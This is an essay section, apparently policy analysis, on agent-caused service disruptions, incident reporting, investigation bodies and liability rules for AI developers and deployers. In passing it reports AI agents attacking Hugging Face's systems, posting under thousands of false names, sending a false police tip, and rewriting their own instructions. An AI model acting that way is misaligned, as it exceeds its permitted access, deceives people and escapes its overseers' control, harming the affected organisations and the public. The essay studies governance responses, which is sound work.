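On Saturday morning the central bank orders the six firms to take their agents off the network and use ordinary software that tries each payment once. It also tells the banks to stop freezing cards automatically. Over Sunday the operator readmits the firms one at a time, because reconnecting them all at once could overload the network again. This applies a version of Maharaj's quarantine to a service.

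The central bank leaves the underlying AI models running because shutting them down would also stop the agents of thousands of hospitals and businesses that had nothing to do with the failure. If the agents involved in the failure belonged to someone who ignored the order or could not be found, the companies renting out computing power could suspend the hardware those agents run on, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

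Some of the six firms will probably be foreign, and a central bank can't give orders to a data centre abroad. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis so that governments don't have to start from nothing. Its example is a 2016 agreement to phase down HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, for which an American-led draft had existed for years. Chatham House also wants allied countries' AI safety institutes to form joint rapid-response teams. For a payment failure, its most useful suggestion may be to extend the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, to shocks that involve AI, because finance ministries and central banks already know each other through that board.

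### Recovery

Card payments work normally again on Monday, but the records are wrong. Suppose 6 million payments went through during the disruption and the network charged 5% of them more than once. The banks have 300,000 purchases to correct. They can do most of this automatically by comparing their records with those of shops and payment firms. If that settles 99% of cases, 3,000 are left for people to check. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 staff.

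This depends on every payment having a number that stays the same when an agent retries it. Without one, nobody can tell a double charge from a customer buying two coffees. It also depends on the shops' records being right. If agents had altered those as well, the banks would need copies from before Thursday that the agents couldn't reach, and recovery could take months.

The best recent precedent is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike distributed on 19 July 2024, which grounded flights around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. Many crashed again every time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them one by one. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing all 8.5 million would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand working years. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that about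 97% of the affected systems were back online, which left roughly 250,000 still offline.

Parametrix, a firm that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Among airlines, a similar fault on similar computers did very different amounts of damage, depending on how each company had organised its work. Most large American carriers were close to normal within about three days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million, because its system for matching crews to flights had fallen too far behind to catch up.

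CrowdStrike's failure supports premise 3 as well as premise 5, since the world recovered from one of the largest outages in history in about a week. But it was an easy case, because the company knew almost immediately that its own update was to blame, and the faulty file didn't change while people were removing it. Agents that were still running might undo some of the repairs, which is why NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume. In the payment example, the operator should keep the six firms' agents off the network until it has a rule on retries.

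### Emergency plans and reporting rules

China has gone furthest in planning for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and use the same four phases as Chinese law does for natural disasters. The first phase combines preparation and prevention, and early warning is a separate phase.

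Zhang and colleagues find that existing Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and security, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. But after the consumer agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team had warned that it might delete emails and important production data. It is encouraging that regulators acted before a disaster, though a government can restrict software in its own offices far more easily than in millions of homes.

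The US AI Action Plan of 2025 calls for government and industry to add AI to their existing incident response procedures, to minimize the damage AI failures do to critical services (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). More than 400 people attended the May workshop on how to do this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as still needing clarification.

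Most existing legal duties concern reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell the authorities within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

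The EU has two sets of rules for reporting AI incidents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Under a voluntary code that helps them comply, they have two days to report an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have separate reporting duties. The EU has postponed its requirements for such systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

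Few of these rules would clearly apply to the payment failure:

| Rule | Would it require a report of the payment failure? |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, since nobody died and no model escaped its developer's control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not, for similar reasons |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Perhaps, but four days without card payments may not count as irreversible |
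| EU rules for high-risk systems, from 2027 | Probably not, since the Act's high-risk list leaves out fraud detection |
| US federal guidance | No, since it is voluntary and covers actions that nobody instructed |
| EU rules on banks' computer systems | Yes, within a day |

The last row refers to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to European banks and payment firms since January 2025. It covers major failures whatever their cause. Reporting under the act would alert the central bank quickly, but six firms could each report at first only that the network was overloaded, without mentioning an agent.

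The federal guidance would not cover the failure because it defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition, but the payment agents did what their deployers wanted and together stopped a country's shops. Rules limited to misbehaving agents will not cover the kind of damage that makes competing swarms a distinct problem. Governments could fix this fairly easily by also requiring a report whenever an essential service fails and agents made up much of its traffic.

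Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This criticism has some merit, as only one of the ten practices is mainly about the people and organisations an agent has affected.

Existing reporting rules didn't fully cover even the attack on Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, reports that California officials considered it below the threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned. The brief recommends that developers also report near misses and incidents during testing, keep specified records, and make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Of these changes, better tracing would have helped most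 in the payment failure, where the operator spent most of Friday finding out whose requests it was receiving.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October the White House's new AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In July an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. If Anthropic had been required to report within 24 hours of finding out, the police would have heard a few days sooner at most, whereas better monitoring could have alerted them two months sooner.

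### The standards OpenAI proposed

In September, after researchers found its agents' messages on other people's websites, OpenAI said it was "past time" for standards on when and how to share misalignment incidents, Gizmodo reported. It then asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting and independent assessment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents, and it planned to begin publishing such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

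OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* followed on 21 September. It proposes a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible, along with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. A common reporting format would let investigators compare incidents at different companies, and let a government warn others without translating its warning into their terms.

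OpenAI stood to gain from proposing this, because it had just had the worst publicity of any developer and a shared standard would make its rivals disclose their failures too. That doesn't make the proposal bad, but a standard written mainly by developers will probably focus on what happens inside laboratories. The payment firms and banks in the example don't develop advanced models, but they would have the evidence that mattered.

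### Who would investigate

OpenAI chose who would examine the attack on Hugging Face. Senators from both parties sent the company questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026), but their offices can't reconstruct what 1,200 agents did. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes a *Guardian* article by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who point out that no government agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to establish the technical facts.

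Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create an agency to investigate AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, and airlines have to preserve wreckage and records. The AI agency would open an investigation only when an incident met clear conditions, would protect some confidential information, and could bring in outside specialists such as METR. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* had already proposed an independent investigation agency and a way for the public to report incidents.

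The main practical objection to an NTSB-style agency for AI is that it would be too slow. When people suggested an NTSB for cybersecurity some years ago, Tatyana Bolton of the R Street Institute said the timelines alone would make it "almost impossible" (R Street Institute, *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*). She preferred to clarify who does what during an incident. The NTSB often takes more than a year to finish a report, which is a long time for AI agents, but it usually publishes the basic facts within about a month. An AI agency could do the same, and that would be soon enough to tell other countries' payment networks to limit retries.

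The United States tried a weaker version in 2022, when it set up a Cyber Safety Review Board of officials and company experts. The board published a harshly critical report on a Chinese break-in at Microsoft, but it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating break-ins at American phone companies. Congress could give a new agency legal powers and a protected budget, which would make it harder to ignore or abolish.

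An investigator also needs people to be frank. Hoefer points out that a report explaining what engineers knew and when helps someone suing the company as much as it helps other developers. The NTSB reduces this problem by keeping its work separate from lawsuits. Nobody may use its conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a lawsuit. Zhang and colleagues recommend that companies do something similar internally, with reviews that look for causes without punishing the people involved. Courts can still decide who was at fault, as long as they gather their own evidence.

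For the payment failure, the agency would need the records of all six firms and the banks, because no single firm's records show the cause. It would probably conclude that nobody broke a rule but that a rule was needed. The NTSB can only recommend changes, whereas *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes letting a government agency order all the relevant AI providers to improve their security after an incident. That power seems justified when the remedy is as cheap as a limit on retries, but an agency that could order expensive changes would face much more resistance to its investigations.

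### Preparing and preventing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known case for resilience in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, and expect its effects on society to take decades to arrive. They want governments to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks, because nobody can predict which risks will turn out to be real and better defences are useful in many futures. They think drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Confining advanced AI to a few companies, for instance, would leave everyone dependent on the same few systems.

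Preparing for the payment failure fits their argument well because offline cards and printed phone lists would help after a flood, a cyberattack or a clash between swarms. A government can therefore buy them without settling any debate about the future of AI. As an example of learning from experience, they cite the US stock market crash of May 2010, after which regulators introduced new automatic limits on trading.

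Their argument is weaker where it relies on slow change. They observe that companies adopt AI cautiously where mistakes are dangerous, which may well remain true of hospitals. But OpenClaw reached Chinese local governments within months, before regulators had restricted it. Learning from experience also works only if the first bad experience is survivable, and a stock market crash that mostly reversed within the hour is a mild example.

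The main objection to resilience is that it draws money and attention away from prevention. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. Prevention and resilience do sometimes compete. In the earlier example, payment failures cost €30 million a year on average. A preventive measure that halved their frequency would save €15 million a year, and so would a fallback that halved the damage from each one. But both together would save only €22.5 million, because the fallback has less to do once failures are rarer. If each cost €10 million a year, either would be worth buying on its own, but adding the second would save only €7.5 million more a year, which is less than it costs.

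Preparation can also make people careless. Towns behind a new levee often build more houses on the flood plain, so a flood that comes over the top destroys more than it would have before. A country with an excellent fallback for card payments might likewise let firms connect more agents to the network with fewer checks.

In practice, though, prevention and preparation rarely come out of the same budget. A hospital that signs an agreement with its suppliers isn't using money meant for a laboratory's monitoring of its agents, and the hospital can't retrain a model. Prevention and preparation may both compete more with spending after a disruption than with each other. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. The two researchers estimated that a dollar spent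 on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. If voters treat AI disruptions the same way, politicians will be tempted to neglect both prevention and preparation and to spend generously afterwards.

The objection is strongest for irreversible losses, because only prevention helps against them. For a four-day payment failure, the cheap measures on both sides are worth buying now, and the expensive ones should wait until there is a better estimate of how often such a failure will happen.

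## What developers and deployers are responsible for

Premise 6 is that people can treat AI disruptions as a recurring hazard and still hold developers and deployers responsible for them. A Minnesota court decided a simpler case of this kind in 1910. During a storm in Duluth, the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock and replaced the ropes as they wore through, because the ship might have sunk on the open lake. The waves drove it against the dock and did $500 in damage. The judges agreed that the crew had acted sensibly but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage.

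So calling something a hazard doesn't have to excuse anyone from responsibility. But in Duluth there was one ship and one dock. Damage from competing swarms can come from dozens of companies whose agents each contributed very little, which makes it much harder to say who should pay.

### Cause, blame and the duty to repair

People are causally responsible for harm if they helped cause it, morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, and legally responsible if a court can make them pay or punish them for it. An engineer who ignores an alarm deserves blame even if, by luck, no harm follows. A company whose agent sends a few extra requests may help cause an outage without deserving blame, because it couldn't tell that the service was nearly full. An agent can also cause harm, but Shapira and colleagues reserve the word "responsibility" for people and institutions, which is sensible because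 nobody can collect damages from an agent.

The duty to repair is separate from blame, as the Duluth case shows. Instead of suing OpenAI after the July attack, Hugging Face partnered with it to repair the damage, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). In October the White House's AI task force told developers to fix any harm their models do, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such repair can start at once, which is good for the victims, but it leaves open whether anyone did wrong. A company that always pays and never changes is only treating the damage as a cost of business. Premise 6 requires both that somebody pays and that somebody has a reason to prevent the next disruption.

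### Four liability rules

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, people must pay for harm they cause by taking less care than a reasonable person would. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's version as covering injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill". In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a rough test for carelessness. A party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. For example, if limiting an agent's spending costs €1,000 and removes a 1% chance of a €1 million loss, the expected saving is €10,000, so leaving out the limit is careless.

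Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to people who keep tigers or blast rock. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that the rule affects how much of an activity people undertake, as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose each extra agent earns its deployer €100 a year and, even with every reasonable precaution, does €150 of harm to strangers. A careful deployer who is liable only for negligence will keep adding agents because it doesn't have to pay for that harm. Under strict liability, it would lose €50 a year on each extra agent, so it would stop adding them.

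Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. An agent could be defective because its design is dangerous or because it came without a warning about a known fault. The injured person usually doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but does have to prove the defect.

Joint liability governs how liable parties divide the damages, so courts can combine it with any of the other rules. When several parties are liable for the same harm, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them. Whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares.

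### The "act of God" defence

In 1872, extraordinary rain burst the banks of ornamental lakes on an estate in Cheshire, and the flood swept away four bridges. The English courts excused the owner because nobody could reasonably have anticipated such rain. This defence, known as an "act of God", applies when a natural event causes the harm and no reasonable foresight or care would have prevented it.

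Judges later became less generous. The Scottish town of Greenock had altered the course of a stream to make a children's paddling pool, and after very heavy rain the water ran down a street and damaged a railway company's property. In 1917 the House of Lords held the town liable. The judges reasoned that anyone who replaces a natural channel must make sure the new one can cope even with extraordinary rain. A hospital that replaces its staff with agents is in a similar position, because the new arrangement should cope with a disruption at least as well as the old one did.

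AI developers can't use this defence directly, since agents aren't natural events. But they have several others that also depend on the harm having been unforeseeable. A negligence claim would usually fail if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Many business contracts excuse a party that couldn't perform because of events beyond its control. European product law has a "development risk" defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time.

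All these arguments get weaker as disruptions recur. Suppose the owner of a mapping service could enforce a quota for €20,000 a year. Before any outage has happened, the owner might reasonably estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an outage that does €3.4 million of damage. The expected loss is then €3,400 a year, so going without a quota is defensible. After two such outages in three years, a reasonable estimate is at least one in two. The expected loss is then at least €1.7 million a year, and going without a quota is no longer defensible.

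Premises 4 and 6 therefore support each other. If AI disruptions are regular enough to plan for, they are regular enough for companies to guard against. A developer that tells governments to expect these events every year can't then claim in court that nobody could have expected this one. It could still argue that it expected some disruption but not this kind, since courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. That argument would be fair the first time a new kind of failure occurs, but it wouldn't work for service overload, which engineers have known about for decades.

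### Who answers for the 34th swarm

Suppose the mapping service shared by a hundred delivery companies fails on a Friday night when a 34th company's swarm raises its demand. Late ambulances leave several patients with injuries that cost €3.4 million in treatment and lost earnings.

The 34th company was unlucky to come last and is no more to blame than the other 33, unless it could see how full the service was. Its swarm did exactly what theirs had already done, and if any one of the 34 had held back, the load would have been 9,990 requests a second and the service would have worked.

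Courts usually decide whether an act caused harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. By this test, all 34 companies caused the outage. If a 35th swarm joins, however, the load is 10,050, and each of the 35 companies can show that the service would have failed even without its own swarm. Under a literal reading of the test, nobody then caused the outage, although more companies took part in it. A Wisconsin court faced a similar puzzle in 1927, when two fires merged and destroyed a man's property, which either fire would have destroyed alone. The court made the railway that had started one of the fires pay for all the damage. A modern court would probably also refuse to excuse the 35 companies, though each contributed far too little to cause the outage alone.

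Proving that the companies were careless is harder. None could see what the others were doing, and if the owner never published a limit, a company might reasonably think that 120 requests a second was acceptable. Dividing the blame also requires a limit. The 66 restrained swarms sent 5,940 of the 10,020 requests, so a judge who divided the bill by traffic would charge the careful companies 59% of it. Dividing it by the requests above 90 would be much fairer, but someone would have to have set that limit beforehand.

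The delivery companies also lost money, and most of them would probably get none of it back from each other. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between parties with no contract. In an English case from 1972, a contractor cut the power cable to a metal factory. The factory recovered £768 for the metal in its furnace, but not the £1,767 it lost because it couldn't process any more until the power returned. Most of the damage from a failed online service is of the second kind, so under existing law the companies that suffer these losses will have to bear a lot of them, even if everyone agrees who caused them.

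Suppose 30 of the 34 swarms run on one developer's model. The developer can point out that it sold each company a working tool and didn't choose anyone's request rate. This answer is reasonable if the companies raised their rates themselves, but weaker if the model raised them all on the same evening as part of performing its tasks well.

The early internet had a similar problem. In October 1986, congestion cut the flow of data between two sites in Berkeley from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Van Jacobson, a researcher at one of the sites, helped to solve this by making computers send less whenever the network lost their data, and nearly all computers have done something similar since. A developer could likewise make its agents slow down whenever a service has trouble responding. Since the remedy is almost forty years old, leaving it out looks like a design defect. Customers may prefer agents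 that don't slow down, because those would get more maps than their rivals, so developers need the threat of liability to make slowing down the default.

If a delivery company removed that setting, it would bear more of the blame. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model law for American states that treats developers as manufacturers unless someone else has substantially altered the AI model.

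The negligence case is strongest against the service owner. It was the only party that could see all the traffic, it sold access to ambulance services, and it could have set a quota at very little cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which here is clearly the owner. The ambulance services might also be liable for part of the cost if they carried no stored maps.

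The duty to compensate users should not apply to every service that agents overload. The Wikimedia Foundation gives its data away, and it might have to stop doing so if it owed users compensation whenever scrapers overloaded its servers. A fair rule would probably depend on whether the owner charges for the service and knows that people rely on it in emergencies.

### Three ways to divide the bill

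How much the patients receive depends on who was at fault and on which of those companies can pay. If a court holds all 34 companies liable but 14 are bankrupt or impossible to find, the patients can collect only from the other 20.

| Rule | What the 20 companies pay | What the patients receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | €100,000 each | €2 million | Patients bear the missing shares |
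| Joint liability | €170,000 each, if they split the bill equally | €3.4 million | The richest company may have to pay first and chase the rest |
| A statute makes the service owner pay | Nothing directly | €3.4 million, if the owner can pay | The companies have less reason to hold back |

Under liability by share, patients lose the compensation owed by any company that goes bankrupt, even if they have never dealt with it, although the rule seems fair to the companies. Joint liability is better for the patients, and it would give solvent companies a good reason to press the owner for a quota, much as American nuclear operators have a reason to inspect one another's plants. Its main drawback is that one large retailer might owe €3.4 million because its swarm sent 30 requests too many.

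The simplest rule is a statute that makes the owner of the shared resource liable. Patients wouldn't have to find 34 companies or prove anything about their agents. The owner could recover the money through fees and penalties for overuse, which would restore the companies' reason to limit their use. This is the best of the three rules for an outage like this one, but it works less well for the open internet, where nobody owns the shared resource and legislators would have to make someone else liable, most likely the developers.

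Most American proposals for joint liability wouldn't settle this case. The Future of Life Institute's model law, for instance, would allow joint liability among parties in the "value chain" of one model, such as its developer and the business that sells an agent built on it. But the 34 delivery companies are rivals, and some use different models. A law that follows a single product from developer to user won't cover damage caused by interactions among many products.

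### Tracing an agent to its owner

Courts can divide damages only among companies they can identify. The California Supreme Court tried to work around this limit in 1980, in a case about DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women. Some of the women's daughters later developed cancer, and by then they couldn't tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court allowed the daughters to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

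A similar rule would help the patients if nobody knew which of the hundred swarms had raised their demand. Each company would owe €34,000. But the 66 companies whose swarms hadn't raised their demand would pay as much as the 34 whose swarms had, so no company would gain by being careful. Tracing the swarms responsible therefore matters for preventing harm as well as for compensating patients.

It is also difficult because an agent can use any name. OpenAI's agents posted under 3,700 names on DseWiki, and Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks. Their own agents were vulnerable to strangers posing as the agents' owners, so even an agent that has been told who its owner is can end up acting for someone else.

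*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. Such a scheme might work like number plates. A deployer proves its identity to a registrar and receives a digital key. Its agent signs each request with the key, and the service checks the signature before answering. The service sees only a number, while the registrar keeps the name and reveals it when a court asks. This lets people use agents without every website knowing whose they are. NIST made agent identity one of the priorities of a programme it announced in February 2026.

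Identification would also make the mapping service easier to protect. Its owner could reserve 9,500 of its 10,000 requests for identified companies, 95 for each of the hundred, and leave 500 for everyone else. An anonymous swarm could use up those 500 requests but not the ones reserved for the companies. A company also couldn't double its quota by registering a second swarm, because both swarms would be identified as belonging to it.

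Criminals will avoid identification or steal someone else's key. An identifier on a hijacked agent would point to the victim of the hijacking, so investigators should treat it as a starting point. Even so, an identifier might have saved the operator in the payment example most of that Friday.

### Dividing the duties

Developers and deployers should have duties that match what each can do. Only the developer can test a thousand copies of a model together before anyone buys it. Once an agent is in use, the deployer is the only one who knows what access it has given the agent, such as the password to a hospital's records.

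| | Developer | Deployer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a disruption | Test the model, including many copies together, and warn of known faults | Give the agent only the permissions its task needs, and supervise it | Make agents traceable and keep logs |
| During it | Restrict or withdraw the model if it is at fault | Shut down the agent | Tell the people affected |
| Afterwards | Correct the fault for every customer | Reverse what the agent did, where possible | Give investigators the records and help pay for repairs |

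These duties depend on each other. A developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so it should test downloadable models more thoroughly before release. A deployer can supervise an agent only if the developer has provided a log that a person can read and a reliable way to stop the agent.

Current agents need close supervision. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could carry out tasks such as sending emails but didn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and should go to a person. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions, so after a few weeks an agent might be following instructions that neither its developer nor its deployer had written. The deployer should still be responsible for those instructions, because it allowed the agent to edit them.

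A family that uses an agent to book holidays can't supervise it the way a bank can supervise its own agents. Developers should therefore bear more of the responsibility for consumer products. They could, for example, set a spending limit that customers have to raise deliberately.

In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, the developer and the deployer were different organisations. Anthropic had trained the model that attacked an open-source project, and the institute had run it with internet access. Both made the incident possible. Joseph Steinberg, a cybersecurity consultant, told Lake that all AI testing should take place on servers without internet access, which would have protected the project. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it alone was responsible for the warnings it missed.

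Stronger parties may try to shift their duties by contract. A developer could use its terms of service to make customers cover any claim against it, and a small business would have little choice but to agree. A second model law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void such terms when they protect the developer of an advanced model. This seems right, since otherwise the duties in the table would fall on whichever party had less bargaining power.

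### The law in December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software and AI, even if they weren't at fault. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a failure to provide security updates can count as a defect, and companies can't exclude their liability for it by contract. A court can presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, which will help people injured by an agent whose workings even its developer can't fully explain.

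Products already on the market stay under the old 1985 rules. But a substantial update may bring a product under the new directive, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. Developers change their agents so often that the old rules probably won't protect them for long.

Many governments are late in writing the EU's product liability directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Individuals generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it, so a patient in Spain may have to wait to use it. Countries also differ on the development-risk defence. Germany keeps it for most products, while Finland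 doesn't allow it, so a developer could be liable for a new kind of failure in Finland but not for the same failure in Germany.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injuries and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. In the mapping failure, an injured patient might have a claim, but a delivery company that lost an evening's sales would not. The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers and sellers, so it doesn't cover a deployer who merely set a sound agent's permissions carelessly.

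In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made claims of that kind easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against careless deployers therefore depend on the negligence laws of the 27 member states.

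California has taken a simpler step with Assembly Bill 316, which added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code and has been in force since 1 January 2026. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer argue in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. In the mapping case, each of the 34 delivery companies would use those arguments and blame the other 33, so the statute wouldn't change much.

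No equivalent federal law exists, though Congress has several proposals. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and it wouldn't override stronger state laws. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would clearly help a company in Hugging Face's position, but it would probably do less for the patients, because the swarms' extra requests were intended and weren't directed against anyone.

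Other proposals assign liability differently. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Senator Josh Hawley wants developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act could make a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and then let the deployer recover what it can from the developer.

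The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. That is close to what premise 6 requires, but it isn't clear that existing law makes them liable. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted by Stanciuc).

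### Strict liability for developers

Weil proposes that the law treat developing the most advanced AI like keeping wild animals. Under this rule, called strict liability, developers would pay for the harm their systems do, however careful they had been. Slabe points out that OpenAI would then owe damages for the July attack without anyone having to prove negligence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, also urged Congress, at a hearing Hawley held on 30 September, to adopt strict liability for developers.

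This rule is attractive because outsiders rarely know what reasonable care would have been. Hugging Face couldn't have known in July which of OpenAI's alarms had sounded or who had dismissed them. Under strict liability, compensation doesn't depend on those facts, and the developer, which knows its own systems best, decides which precautions are worth taking.

Critics argue that making developers pay for the harm their agents do would deter useful work. The argument has some merit, because developers keep only a small part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations. Suppose an agent is worth €50 million a year to its users, does €4 million of unavoidable harm to strangers, and earns its developer €1 million. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it loses €3 million a year and may withdraw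 an agent that does far more good than harm.

But the developer could also raise its prices. The users gain €50 million, so most of them would probably pay a few million more between them, and the people who benefit from the agent would then pay for the harm it does. The objection is much stronger for models that people download for free, since their developers have no price to raise.

Some legislators would move in the opposite direction. An Illinois bill filed in February would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that these harms include at least $1 billion in property damage and the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. A developer that was careless but not reckless would then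 be liable for small disruptions but not for the largest ones. Critics of the natural-disaster comparison have most reason to fear this outcome, and Illinois could produce it without adopting that comparison.

Liability also works poorly when losses are larger than a company's assets. A developer worth €10 billion might have a 1% chance of causing €200 billion in damage. The expected harm is €2 billion, but the developer can lose only the €10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is €100 million. It would refuse to spend €300 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the expected harm to others is much larger than the safeguard's cost.

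Weil proposed a partial remedy in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay while it still had the money. The Hugging Face attack looks like such a case, but Hugging Face never sued, so no court could award these damages. A small company that depends on a large developer will often make the same choice, which suggests that public authorities should be able to bring such cases.

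Strict liability also leaves much of the mapping problem unsolved, because a court would still need to know whose agents took part and how to divide the loss. This is easy when a tiger escapes from its owner, but the delivery swarms do harm through many agents that would each be harmless alone. Strict liability should therefore apply first to harm that one party's agents clearly caused, such as breaking into a company's systems.

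### Criminal charges

Steinberg wants to go further. He told Lake that if an AI hacks, "the parties that own it should be held responsible criminally", because they receive the profits. He thinks it is insane to treat the AI as an autonomous being.

American law makes such charges difficult. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. A company can be guilty through the acts and intentions of its employees, but an agent isn't an employee. Slabe describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat agents almost like employees, making a company responsible for what its agents do when it controls them and benefits from their work.

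Slabe prefers a new offence, based on a British law under which large organisations can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system had done harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would escape conviction if it could prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. It would bear this burden because it has the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, the alarm of 27 June would presumably be a major part of the evidence before a jury.

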